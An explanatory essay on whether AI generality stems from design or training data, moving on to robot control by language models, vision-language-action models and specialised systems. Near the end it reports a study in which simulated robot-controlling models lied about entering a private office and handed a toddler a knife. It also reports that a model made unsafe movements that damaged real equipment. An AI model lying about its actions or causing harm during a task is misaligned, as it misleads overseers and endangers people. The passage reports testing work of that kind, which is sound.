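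Language models have mostly developed as Ngo expected. GPT-3 and FLAN could both do tasks they had not been trained for. Companies do sell AI as separate services, as Drexler foresaw, but a single model often provides many of them.

Developers still pay to train models on particular kinds of work. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments for reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a modern version of Hanson's argument, that automating each job would require millions of recorded attempts, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating.

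### Different designs trained on the same data

If what a network has absorbed matters most, networks with different designs should behave alike after learning from the same data. James Betker, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he had seen this while training many generative models. Given enough weights and training time, he wrote, models trained on the same dataset converged on the same behaviour. This was his impression, and he gave no measurements to support it.

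In 2024, a team at Nvidia led by Roger Waleffe trained a Transformer and a Mamba-2 network, each with about 8 billion weights, on the same text. Mamba-2 compresses all earlier text into a running summary of fixed size, while a Transformer can access every earlier token. Mamba-2 matched or beat the Transformer on many standard tests, but it did worse when it had to copy from the prompt or learn from examples in it. A hybrid of the two designs beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. The models' knowledge therefore depended mostly on the text, but their ability to learn from a prompt also depended on the design.

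Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied both design and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public text collection, then trained small models on combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. The earliest collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the latest came from a scrape of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to identify pages that improve a model.

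At the largest scale tested, the newer data had the same effect as 12 times more computation, and the newer recipes had the same effect as 3.7 times more. The newest recipe and newest data together had the same effect as about 15 times more computation, less than the 44 times that multiplying the two gains would give, so some of the gains overlapped.

The results also varied with the subject matter of the text. Training on the Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, gave worse results than training on the older Reddit collection. Patel and Han's tests consisted mainly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and much of the Pile probably helped little with those.

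They warn against concluding that design hardly mattered. Many changes to the recipes were meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit. Small models may gain more from careful filtering because they have less room for useless text. The comparison also starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer.

### From recurrent networks to Transformers

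Before the Transformer, most language models were recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. The most common type was the LSTM (long short-term memory). Researchers measure the value of a new design by its *compute-equivalent gain*, f. If the old design needs computation C to reach a certain loss, the new one needs C/f.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated this gain statistically from 103 published Transformers and 127 other published models. They found that switching to the Transformer improved performance about as much as using seven times more computation. Over nine years, better algorithms and data together reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 20,000. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounted for about 20% of that reduction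 (log 7 / log 20,000).

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both kinds of network themselves and found that the gain depends on scale. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss is a·C^(−α) for the LSTM and b·C^(−β) for the Transformer. Setting the LSTM's loss at C equal to the Transformer's at C/f gives

f = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β).

The Transformer's loss fell faster, which makes β larger than α, so f grows with C. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. At the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues report, the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computation.

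They extended these curves to the amount of computation in use in 2023 and estimated how much each change since the LSTM had saved.

| Change | Estimated saving in computation |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7× |
| All other changes in the estimate | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that one design idea can outweigh many small improvements. But the networks in the experiment had at most 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that the estimate extrapolates the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

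The same result supports Hanson's emphasis on computing power. The Transformer's advantage was modest in small networks and became enormous only because developers increased computation about ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2023. A mind on a 2008 desktop could not have benefited this way. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that designs whose advantage grows with scale make runaway self-improvement less likely, but guesses that the effect is small because of how AI companies probably measure their progress.

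### Why the studies seem to disagree

Patel and Han give most of the credit to data, while Gundlach and colleagues give most of it to one change in design. Much of the difference comes from what each experiment varied. Gundlach's group didn't test different datasets, so they could not measure the effect of data. Patel and Han started after the Transformer had replaced the LSTM.

Whether design accounts for most of the gain depends on the starting date, as a rough calculation shows. In Patel and Han's results, design accounts for log 3.7 / (log 3.7 + log 12), or about 35% of the gain. If the comparison started with LSTMs and included the 29-fold gain that Gundlach's group measured for the Transformer, the gain from design would be 3.7 × 29 = 107-fold, and its share would rise to about 65%. These percentages are only illustrative because the two studies used different measures of performance.

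Neither study covers another cause of progress, reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not include what this later training adds. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky could count reinforcement learning as a better way of learning, while Hanson could count it as more content, because the model absorbed the results of a great many attempts at problems.

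### A short program and a large set of weights

Language models are the kind of broad system that Hanson said would provide better evidence, and the programs that train them can be short. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, which trains a small chat model from scratch with about 8,000 lines of code. The same code is used for history, cooking and arithmetic. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's report that nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training, for about $73. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019.

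*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. These are quick guesses, but they suggest that a short program depends heavily on good text.

The trained model is also complex. If each weight stores 2 to 4 bits, as in the experiments by Marek and colleagues, GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights could hold 375 to 750 megabytes, more than a thousand times the size of nanochat's code. Hanson was right that a broad system needs a mass of detail. He expected many teams to build it up piece by piece, but a single training run can extract it from text in days.

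### Scoring the 2008 predictions

1a3orn went through the debate and judged whose statements would have left a believer less surprised by the next 15 years.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
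| Will improvements to one AI system help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Does progress depend on much more computing power? | Mostly on algorithms | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need accumulated human knowledge? | Much less with the right design | Yes | Unclear |
| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Unclear |

Overall, 1a3orn put Hanson slightly ahead. Several readers disagreed, especially about sharing between AI systems. 1a3orn had pointed out that developers reuse ImageNet networks and merge related models by averaging their weights, but one reader replied that developers mostly retrain their systems and throw the old weights away. Another thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning could not work at all, because he expected each skill to need its own engineering.

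People also disagreed about whether ideas or hardware had held the field back. One reader argued that people in 2008 might eventually have invented Transformers if they had been sent modern chips, but would have got quite far on their existing computers if they had been sent the research papers instead. Gundlach's group found that the Transformer's advantage depends on scale, which casts some doubt on the claim about papers, since much of that advantage would not have appeared on 2008 computers.

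Yudkowsky later claimed that the outcome favoured his side of the debate with Hanson, writing that GPT-3 had a simpler design and generalised more widely than even he had argued for. 1a3orn searched the debate for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalise in this way and did not find one. Yudkowsky had plainly underestimated the need for computation.

### Culture in the weights, or a core without the facts

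In a 2025 article in *Science*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that large models are cultural and social technologies rather than intelligent agents. They compared these models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which help people use information that others have gathered. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know. A language model similarly condenses what people have written, so its breadth comes from the culture that produced the text.

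Retrieving what people already know is a good description of how GPT-3 answers quiz questions. It is less convincing as a full account of the models of 2026, which can work out the rules of small wordless games that nobody has written about. Those models may have practised on similar games, but such practice is different from retrieval.

Karpathy thinks that pretraining gives a model both a large collection of facts and a set of methods for solving problems, and that developers could separate the two. In 2025 he proposed removing most of the facts and keeping the methods, which he called a "cognitive core". This core might need only about a billion weights and would look up facts as needed. He suspected that memorised knowledge holds models back because they rely on it when they should be reasoning.

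A working cognitive core would show that generality does not require a large store of facts in the weights, but it would not prove that design is enough. The core would also have learned its methods from human text, and Hanson counted skills and habits of thought as content, along with facts.

### An experiment that could separate them

Developers' published results can't settle the question. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The losses alone don't show how much of the improvement came from design, data or computation.

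A better experiment would train recurrent networks, Transformers and hybrids on text collections of equal size, some covering many subjects and some only a few, and repeat the training with different amounts of computation. Researchers would remove one field, such as organic chemistry, from every collection. They would then give each trained model a textbook on that field and problems that require applying it, to test learning rather than recall.

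Yudkowsky's view would gain strong support if the scores depended mainly on the models' design, regardless of their earlier training, and Hanson's would if the scores depended mainly on the breadth of that training, regardless of design. Existing results suggest that both would matter. Mamba-2 had trouble learning from prompts because of its design, while in the experiment by Goddard and colleagues the range of the training made the difference. Broad training may therefore help most in a design that can make use of it. If so, how much each factor contributes would depend on the other.

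## Does generality extend to robots?

Language models became general by training on enormous amounts of text, and game agents improved by practising in fast simulators. Robots have much less recorded data and practice to learn from. Few records exist of the exact movements and forces people use when they cook or clean, and a real robot can't practise faster than real time. Several of AlphaGo's critics therefore saw the physical world as the proper test of general intelligence. Etzioni's example was making an omelette, and one of Brooks's was changing a nappy.

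### Moravec's paradox, scarce data and contact

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers fairly easily, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. Moravec attributed this pattern, now known as *Moravec's paradox*, to evolution. Animals have been getting better at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless and people don't notice how much computation they require. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard even where it needs little computation. If Moravec was right, a program could win at Go and still fall far short of a toddler's ability to see and move.

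A shortage of data also made it harder to extend generality to robots. A Google team needed 13 robots and 17 months to collect about 130,000 demonstrations for RT-1, a 2022 neural network that controls robots. Physical Intelligence, an American company, trained its first large robot model on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Reading the text used to train GPT-3 would take a person more than a thousand times that long.

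Contact with objects is also harder to handle than moves on a board. When a stiff arm pushes against a surface, the force is roughly k·x, where k is the arm's stiffness and x is how far beyond the surface its target position lies. If k is 5,000 newtons per metre and the control program's estimate of a dishwasher rack's height is 4 mm too low, the arm presses a plate into the rack with 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. An error of 2 cm would produce 100 newtons. In a camera image, a plate resting on the rack looks almost the same as one the arm is forcing against it.

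Companies such as Tesla and Figure hoped to teach humanoid robots manual skills largely from videos of people at work. Brooks's main objection, in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, was that videos leave out what the hands feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. The essay describes an experiment in which a woman took about four times as long to light a match after researchers numbed her fingertips, although she could still see the match.

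He also rejected the comparison with language models. He argued that learning from huge datasets worked for speech, pictures and text because engineers had already found good ways to capture and encode them. Touch has no comparable tradition, he said, so companies are collecting a lot of the wrong data. This objection is narrower than the ones many sceptics made in the 2010s, because it allows that robots could learn dexterity from the right data.

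### From web pictures to robot movements

A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. It usually starts as a model of images and text, so only the knowledge of how to move has to come from scarce robot data. Google DeepMind built RT-2, an early and influential VLA, in 2023. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers took a large model that had already learned from images and text on the web.
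2. They described each robot command with eight numbers, three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper and one for ending the task. They sorted the values into 256 bins and gave each bin a token, much as DeepMind had done for Gato.
3. They trained the model further on a mixture of web examples and the RT-1 demonstrations, reducing −log p for the correct token whether it stood for a word or a movement. The web examples helped to prevent forgetting.
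4. To control the robot, the model looked at the current picture and the instruction and predicted eight tokens. A program turned them into a movement, and the cycle began again with a new picture.

If the robot's hand can move up to 10 cm in either direction at each step, a bin is about 0.8 mm wide. That is precise enough to pick up a can, but the largest version of RT-2 could choose only one to three movements a second.

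RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations missing from the robot data, such as those with new objects or backgrounds, compared with 32% for RT-1. RT-2 could also place an object on the answer to a simple sum, though none of the demonstrations had involved arithmetic. Knowledge from web data had transferred to a robot. RT-2 could apply the movements in its demonstrations to new objects and new kinds of request, but it could not learn new movements from web data.

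π0, the first large model from Physical Intelligence, produced movements faster and more smoothly. It combined a model of images and text with a smaller network, the "action expert", that outputs the next 50 movements together. For a two-armed robot with 14 numbers per movement, predicting one token at a time would take 700 steps. π0 needed about 10, using a method called *flow matching*.

Let a be the 50 movements from a demonstration, and let z be a list of random numbers of the same length. Training mixes them,

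x = (1 − τ)·z + τ·a,

with τ chosen at random between 0 and 1. As τ rises, x moves in a straight line from noise to the demonstrated movements, and its rate of change is a − z. The network sees x, τ, the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and learns to output a − z. To act, the program starts from fresh noise and repeats x ← x + 0.1·(network's output) ten times.

A simpler network could predict the action a directly, but it would tend to average the demonstrations. If people reached around a glass to the left in half the demonstrations and to the right in the other half, the average path would go through the glass. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left path and others to the right.

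Physical Intelligence trained π0 on data from seven kinds of robot and 68 tasks, and with further training it could fold laundry and assemble boxes. Its successor, π0.5 (2025), was designed to work in homes that were not in its training data. It first generates a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements to carry it out. Only a small part of its training data came from mobile robots doing housework, and the rest included data from other robots, pictures from the web and spoken guidance from people. In new homes it could put dishes in a sink or tidy a bedroom. As Physical Intelligence increased the number of training homes to about 100, the model's performance in a new home approached that of a model trained in the test home. More varied training had helped in the same way in CoinRun.

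Skills can also carry over between robot bodies. In 2023, many laboratories pooled data from 22 kinds of robot for the Open X-Embodiment project. A version of RT-2 trained on the pooled data succeeded about three times as often as the original on skills that appeared in other robots' data but not in its own robot's data. This transfer was much clearer than most transfer between Atari games.

### Moved objects and changed instructions

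VLAs can still rely on the details of their training scenes, as A3C did in Breakout. Many laboratories test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. In 2025 two groups tested models on altered versions of the benchmark. In one, LIBERO-Plus, success rates fell from about 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position. Rewording the instructions had less effect, but only because the models largely ignored them. In the other, LIBERO-PRO, models that had scored over 90% on the standard tasks dropped to 0% on the hardest altered versions. Some kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target object with something else.

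In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) saw a similar failure with MolmoAct, a published VLA. They made three new tasks by setting new goals in existing LIBERO scenes, with familiar furniture and objects, and MolmoAct could not complete any of them.

These results show that a high score on a robot benchmark may be a poor guide to how a VLA would behave after someone moved an object, such as a plate. They don't contradict the evidence from π0.5, whose developers trained it in many homes, because LIBERO's standard training data covers far fewer situations and a model can get a high score by memorising them.

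### A language model ranked above 40 robot policies

In many robot systems, a language model decides what to do next, and a faster, specially trained *policy*, often a VLA, chooses the movements. In September 2026, researchers tested whether a language model could choose the movements too.

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares policies for robot arms on 42 tasks in simulation and 18 on real robots. The simulated tasks use two arms at a table and cover five abilities, including memory and generalisation. In the memory tasks, a robot may have to watch an object disappear on a conveyor belt and later pick out another of the same kind. The generalisation tasks vary the lighting and background and add as many as 25 irrelevant objects.

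In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra three camera views, the positions of both hands and the angles of the arm joints. At each turn, Astra could change any of 14 numbers that set the position, angle and gripper opening of each hand. A conventional program with no learned parts then planned a path for the joints and carried it out. Astra received new pictures and the hand's remaining distance from its target, then output new values, up to 100 times per attempt. It had no ready-made commands such as "pick up", and the researchers did not fine-tune it.

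Astra fully completed 22.48% of 2,100 attempts. DM0.5, the best of the 40 public policies on the leaderboard, averaged 19.34%. The table gives percentage success rates for Astra and two leading policies.

| Ability | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 12 | 30.5 | 11.0 | 12.8 |
| Memory | 6 | 38.7 | 47.4 | 7.3 |
| Open-ended instructions | 8 | 31.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
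| Long sequences | 8 | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Precision | 8 | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Average of the five | 42 | 22.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |

Astra's first place depended on the open-ended instructions, where the robot policies almost always failed. Averaged over the other four abilities, DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%. The four leading policies earned partial-credit scores of 14 to 27 out of 100 for stacking blocks, but less than 5 on a version that depended on a written instruction. Astra's score also fell, from 88 to 48.

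The contrast is even clearer on individual tasks. The next table lists all the tasks on which one side succeeded at least 20% of the time and the other less than 5%.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Best robot policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 60.0 | 0.7 |
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60.0 | 4.7 |
| Align blocks | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Solve an equation | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Stack blocks as instructed | 40.0 | 2.7 |
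| Repeat a sorting sequence | 36.0 | 0.7 |
| Sort objects as instructed | 30.0 | 0.7 |
| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Build a tower | 2.0 | 78.7 |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0.0 | 59.3 |
| Play noughts and crosses | 0.0 | 58.7 |
| Pour balls into a vase | 4.0 | 46.0 |
| Pour liquid into a cup | 4.0 | 42.0 |
| Put away a laptop and headphones | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| Fill a pen holder | 0.0 | 22.0 |

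Astra had presumably learned the rules of noughts and crosses, and it identified the correct tile in the mahjong task, but it could not finish either task. When building a tower, it knocked over the blocks already stacked while reaching for the next one. This is close to Moravec's paradox within a single system, since Astra handled reasoning that people find demanding better than movements they make without thinking.

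### How much the ranking proves

Two other language models used the same controls and did far worse. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% of attempts and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.92%, though DeepSeek-Flash had only ten attempts per task. The software that turned targets into joint movements therefore can't explain Astra's success. The comparison is also evidence against the claim that language models in general can control robots. GPT-5.5 and Astra are both OpenAI models, so the gap between them shows how quickly the ability arrived.

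The comparison with the robot policies is less straightforward. Astra received a written description of each task and of how partial credit worked, which the 40 policies did not have. Its movements used up the simulator's limited steps, but choosing them apparently did not, so it had, in effect, unlimited time to think. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much robot data or material about this benchmark Astra was trained on. However, some of its failures may have come from having no depth measurements and being unable to adjust a movement once it had begun, which is a serious handicap when pouring.

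Zhang's group also tried the real robots but stopped before completing the official test because Astra repeatedly made unreasonable or unsafe movements. Some of these damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Of the 33 attempts the group kept, one succeeded completely. That sample is too selective to give a success rate, but it is a strong reason not to treat the simulated ranking as a measure of readiness for real work.

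### Learning a movement from one demonstration

Developers have tried to give robot models GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from examples. Zhang and colleagues mention two such models, Generalist's GEN-1.5 and Skild AI's S1, which both appeared in August 2026 and use a single demonstration as a guide to a new task. Generalist describes such models as "one-shot learners".

Astra succeeded less often when it was given a demonstration. The researchers chose 34 tasks and ten layouts of each, and gave the model one successful attempt from a different layout of the same task. Astra had succeeded in 22.9% of these cases without a demonstration. It succeeded in 17.9% after seeing the demonstration as pictures and hand positions, and in 12.9% after reading a description of it.

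With the pictures, 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. If the attempts were independent, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so it is uncertain whether the pictures hurt performance. With the written version, 18 failures became successes and 52 successes became failures, which chance can't plausibly explain. Zhang's group suggests that Astra may have copied positions that were right only for the earlier layout, or that a demonstration doesn't help when a model can already identify what the task requires but lacks the precision to do it. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations, and it used only one way of presenting a demonstration.

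Astra was better at correcting itself during an attempt. The researchers took eight layouts in which it had successfully picked up an object and interfered with its cameras or controls without explaining the change. It succeeded in all eight with every picture upside down, in six with left and right swapped, and in four with the coordinates used for movement reversed. In one of those four, it wrote in its notes that it had confused forwards with backwards, then moved the other way. When the researchers shifted each movement by about 10 cm in a random direction, it succeeded in three. These are very small samples of cases it could already solve, but the VLAs tested on LIBERO failed after much smaller changes to the camera.

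### Moving joints, supervising a policy or writing a program

Two months earlier, in July 2026, an Anthropic study had reached a gloomier conclusion. Berman and colleagues had language models move a simulated arm on LIBERO tasks, and the models completed between 0% and 5.5% of them, with Claude Mythos Preview doing best. No model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. The researchers paused the simulator between decisions to find the best the models could do. They estimated that balancing a legged robot in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, while the models needed 2.5 to 5 seconds for each one.

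The July figures and Astra's 22.48% come from different tasks, so they can't show how much progress occurred in between. The July study is more useful for its findings about controls. Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the picture and look up what was there and how far away it was. Depth maps, which contain similar information for the whole picture, made little difference. The model had evidently been failing partly because it could not turn a picture into exact positions.

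Giving the models a trained policy to supervise helped much more. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. All the models did far better than they had alone, but on the 40 standard tasks they all did worse than MolmoAct without a supervisor, because they overruled its correct proposals. On the three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, the strongest supervisors improved on it, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. A general model seems most useful to a specialised policy in situations the policy was not trained on.

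When controlling a real robot dog, the same kinds of model had trouble keeping track of its location. None could complete a loop of the office corridors. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot toward a reflection of its target in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

Language models are much better at writing a program that controls a robot than at choosing each movement. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not even connect to a robot dog by itself. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 could do everything that two teams of Anthropic employees had managed in the original experiment, about 20 times as fast as the faster team. The employees were not robotics experts, and much of the work was programming.

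A program can also run quickly after the slow model has finished writing it. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports on programs that a research team developed with Claude Opus 5.5 for a real two-armed robot. The robot attempted eight tasks 30 times each without the model's involvement, and the programs worked in 92% of trials. This is far more reliable than Astra's direct control, but each program did a task its makers had prepared for. As in the 2010s, the general ability belongs to the programmer and not necessarily to the program.

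Zhang's group tested this by having Astra write a program for two simulated hands to play "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" on a piano. After 33 attempts, the program scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means every note is right and none is missing. A reference player trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.89. The group then ran the program on other music without letting Astra revise it. It scored 0.90 on a C major scale, which uses only white keys, but 0.56 on a D major scale and 0.68 on the original tune moved up two semitones. Astra could presumably have written a new program for each piece, so the lower scores reflect the limits of this program rather than of Astra.

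### Progress in the autumn of 2026

The evaluation company Playground combines results from many robot benchmarks into an index that estimates the odds of one system outscoring another on the same benchmark. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the leading system's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, then about every five weeks from September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 reached odds of 50 to 1 in early November, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached about 100 to 1 on 17 November. Language models now hold the top two places, above every model designed for robots. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations".

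Performance on precision tasks, where the first Astra did so badly, has started to improve. Playground found no measurable progress on them in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds on these tasks rose 21-fold over the next three months.

These gains are less clear evidence that general ability extends to robots. Across 21 language models, skill at programming predicted skill at controlling robots fairly well. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher than its programming scores predicted, or about nine times the odds, and measures of general intelligence did not explain the difference. Playground thinks developers have begun to fine-tune their models for robots, although its public data can't confirm this. If so, the latest improvements came partly from specialised training, as did the many other skills that developers have added to general models.

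Success on real robots remains limited. The best language model finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks in a real-robot version of RoboDojo, and each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Playground calculates that the model would finish nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continued, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. The higher estimate relies on only three months of rapid progress, and Playground has some interest in the subject because it sells evaluations.

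A test on a simulated humanoid robot from the same month shows which household skills language models still lack. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks for a robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced a task five times, keeping only the notes and programs it wrote, and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. This design comes closer than most robot tests to measuring how well a system learns a new job from a little experience.

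GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart at the end of a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

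The failures fit Brooks's argument reasonably well. Piano keys and abacus beads are rigid, stay in known places and move in one direction. A shirt changes shape whenever the hand touches it, and a plate has to slide between prongs that the hand may hide from the camera. However, the successes at fitting parts onto a cart suggest that vision and a few practice attempts can be enough for some precise work. The test also took place in a simulator, so its results depended on how accurately the program reproduced cloth and contact.

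### Good conduct in text and in a simulated room

Generality would also require a model to apply what it knows about proper behaviour when it controls a body. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* by describing six everyday situations to five recent Claude models in writing, and then having the models control a simulated robot in the same situations. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings and behaved much worse when they controlled the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

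The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates do not show how often such failures would happen in ordinary use. The two examples seem to have different causes. A model may bring the knife because it has not recognised what it is holding or who is in front of it, which better perception could fix. The denials are harder to explain this way, since the model had at least identified the truth as a possibility. In both cases, a text-only test would have given too favourable a picture.

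### A stranger's kitchen

Much of the disagreement could be tested by sending robots to do ordinary jobs in unfamiliar homes. Researchers could choose 100 homes that none of the developers had seen, and have the same model of robot load the dishwasher, start a load of laundry and make an omelette in each. A general language model would control the robot in some trials, a VLA in others, and both together in the rest. The robot would have to work in real time, and the researchers would count breakages and dangerous movements as well as finished jobs. For comparison, newly hired cleaners would do the same jobs in the same homes.

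To test Brooks's claim, half the robots would train and work with touch sensors in their hands and half with cameras alone, using the same number of hours of data. If the camera-only robots came close to the cleaners in speed and reliability, Brooks would be wrong that robots need touch. If they stopped improving at a much lower level while the robots with touch sensors kept improving, he would be right about the data, and companies could collect different data instead of giving up on learning.

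The developers would also need to disclose how much robot data their language models had trained on. If a model trained on almost none did well in the kitchens, its skill would have transferred from text, pictures and programming, the outcome sceptics of the 2010s thought least likely. If only models trained on a great deal of robot data did well, one set of weights could still hold both physical and verbal skills, but the physical skills would have required extensive training of their own.

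## Where specialised systems still win and general models are uneven

With simulated robot arms, GPT-6 Astra did well on written instructions but badly on precise movements, where policies trained for robots beat it. The sceptics of the 2010s would have expected both results. Littman had argued that a device does its one job better when it has less irrelevant equipment, and Marcus had argued that skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at another. Both observations still hold in some cases, even though one network can now do a very wide range of tasks.

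The claims that specialised systems still win at some tasks and that general models are uneven need separate evidence. A general model could lose to a specialist at every task and still be about equally capable across them. It could also beat the specialists in half of all fields and be useless in the rest.

### Chess, weather and protein structure

The chess engine Stockfish has a rating of about 3,600 on the lists that rank chess programs. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for language models on Google's Kaggle site, and Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, put its strength at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. The two figures come from different scales. Taken at face value, the usual formula for a player's expected score,

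1 / (1 + 10^(rating difference / 400)),

gives o3 about one point in a million games.

Newer language models have replaced o3, but a chess engine's search advantage doesn't depend on which model it plays. A language model that wrote 1,000 tokens a second and needed 20 tokens per position would examine 50 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The engine also applies the rules exactly, while a model that follows the game in text can lose track of a piece.

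A Transformer can play strong chess without search. In 2024 DeepMind trained one with 270 million weights on 10 million games that Stockfish had annotated, and it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the site Lichess. Lack of search therefore doesn't fully explain the weaker play of much larger language models. They probably played worse because chess was a tiny part of their training.

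In weather forecasting, the obstacle for general models is the amount of output. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about 1.04 million points on a global grid, and predicts all 236 million of them six hours ahead. A language model that wrote 1,000 numbers a second would need 2.7 days to write out one such prediction. GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. It has only 37 million weights, trained on 39 years of weather records, and it beat the leading conventional forecasting program on 90% of 1,380 measures.

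Specialised systems also still lead at predicting how proteins fold. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose function depends on its shape. In a 2020 competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes with a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurement. GPT-6 models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its amino acid sequence, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's tests.

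Cost matters as much as accuracy in protein structure prediction, because biologists want predictions in bulk. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) describes an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, which the research institute Biohub released with its specialised protein models. If a general model could do the same work for ten cents a protein, it would cost $110 million.

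### A puzzle solver with 7 million weights

On reasoning puzzles, a small specialist has beaten many much larger general models. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network with two layers and at most 7 million weights. It keeps three lists of numbers: the puzzle x, its current answer y, and a scratchpad z. It solves a puzzle by using the same small network again and again:

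1. Update the scratchpad from all three lists, z ← net(x, y, z), six times.
2. Update the answer from the scratchpad, y ← net(y, z), once.
3. Do steps 1 and 2 three times in all, which makes one round of improvement.
4. Run up to 16 rounds.

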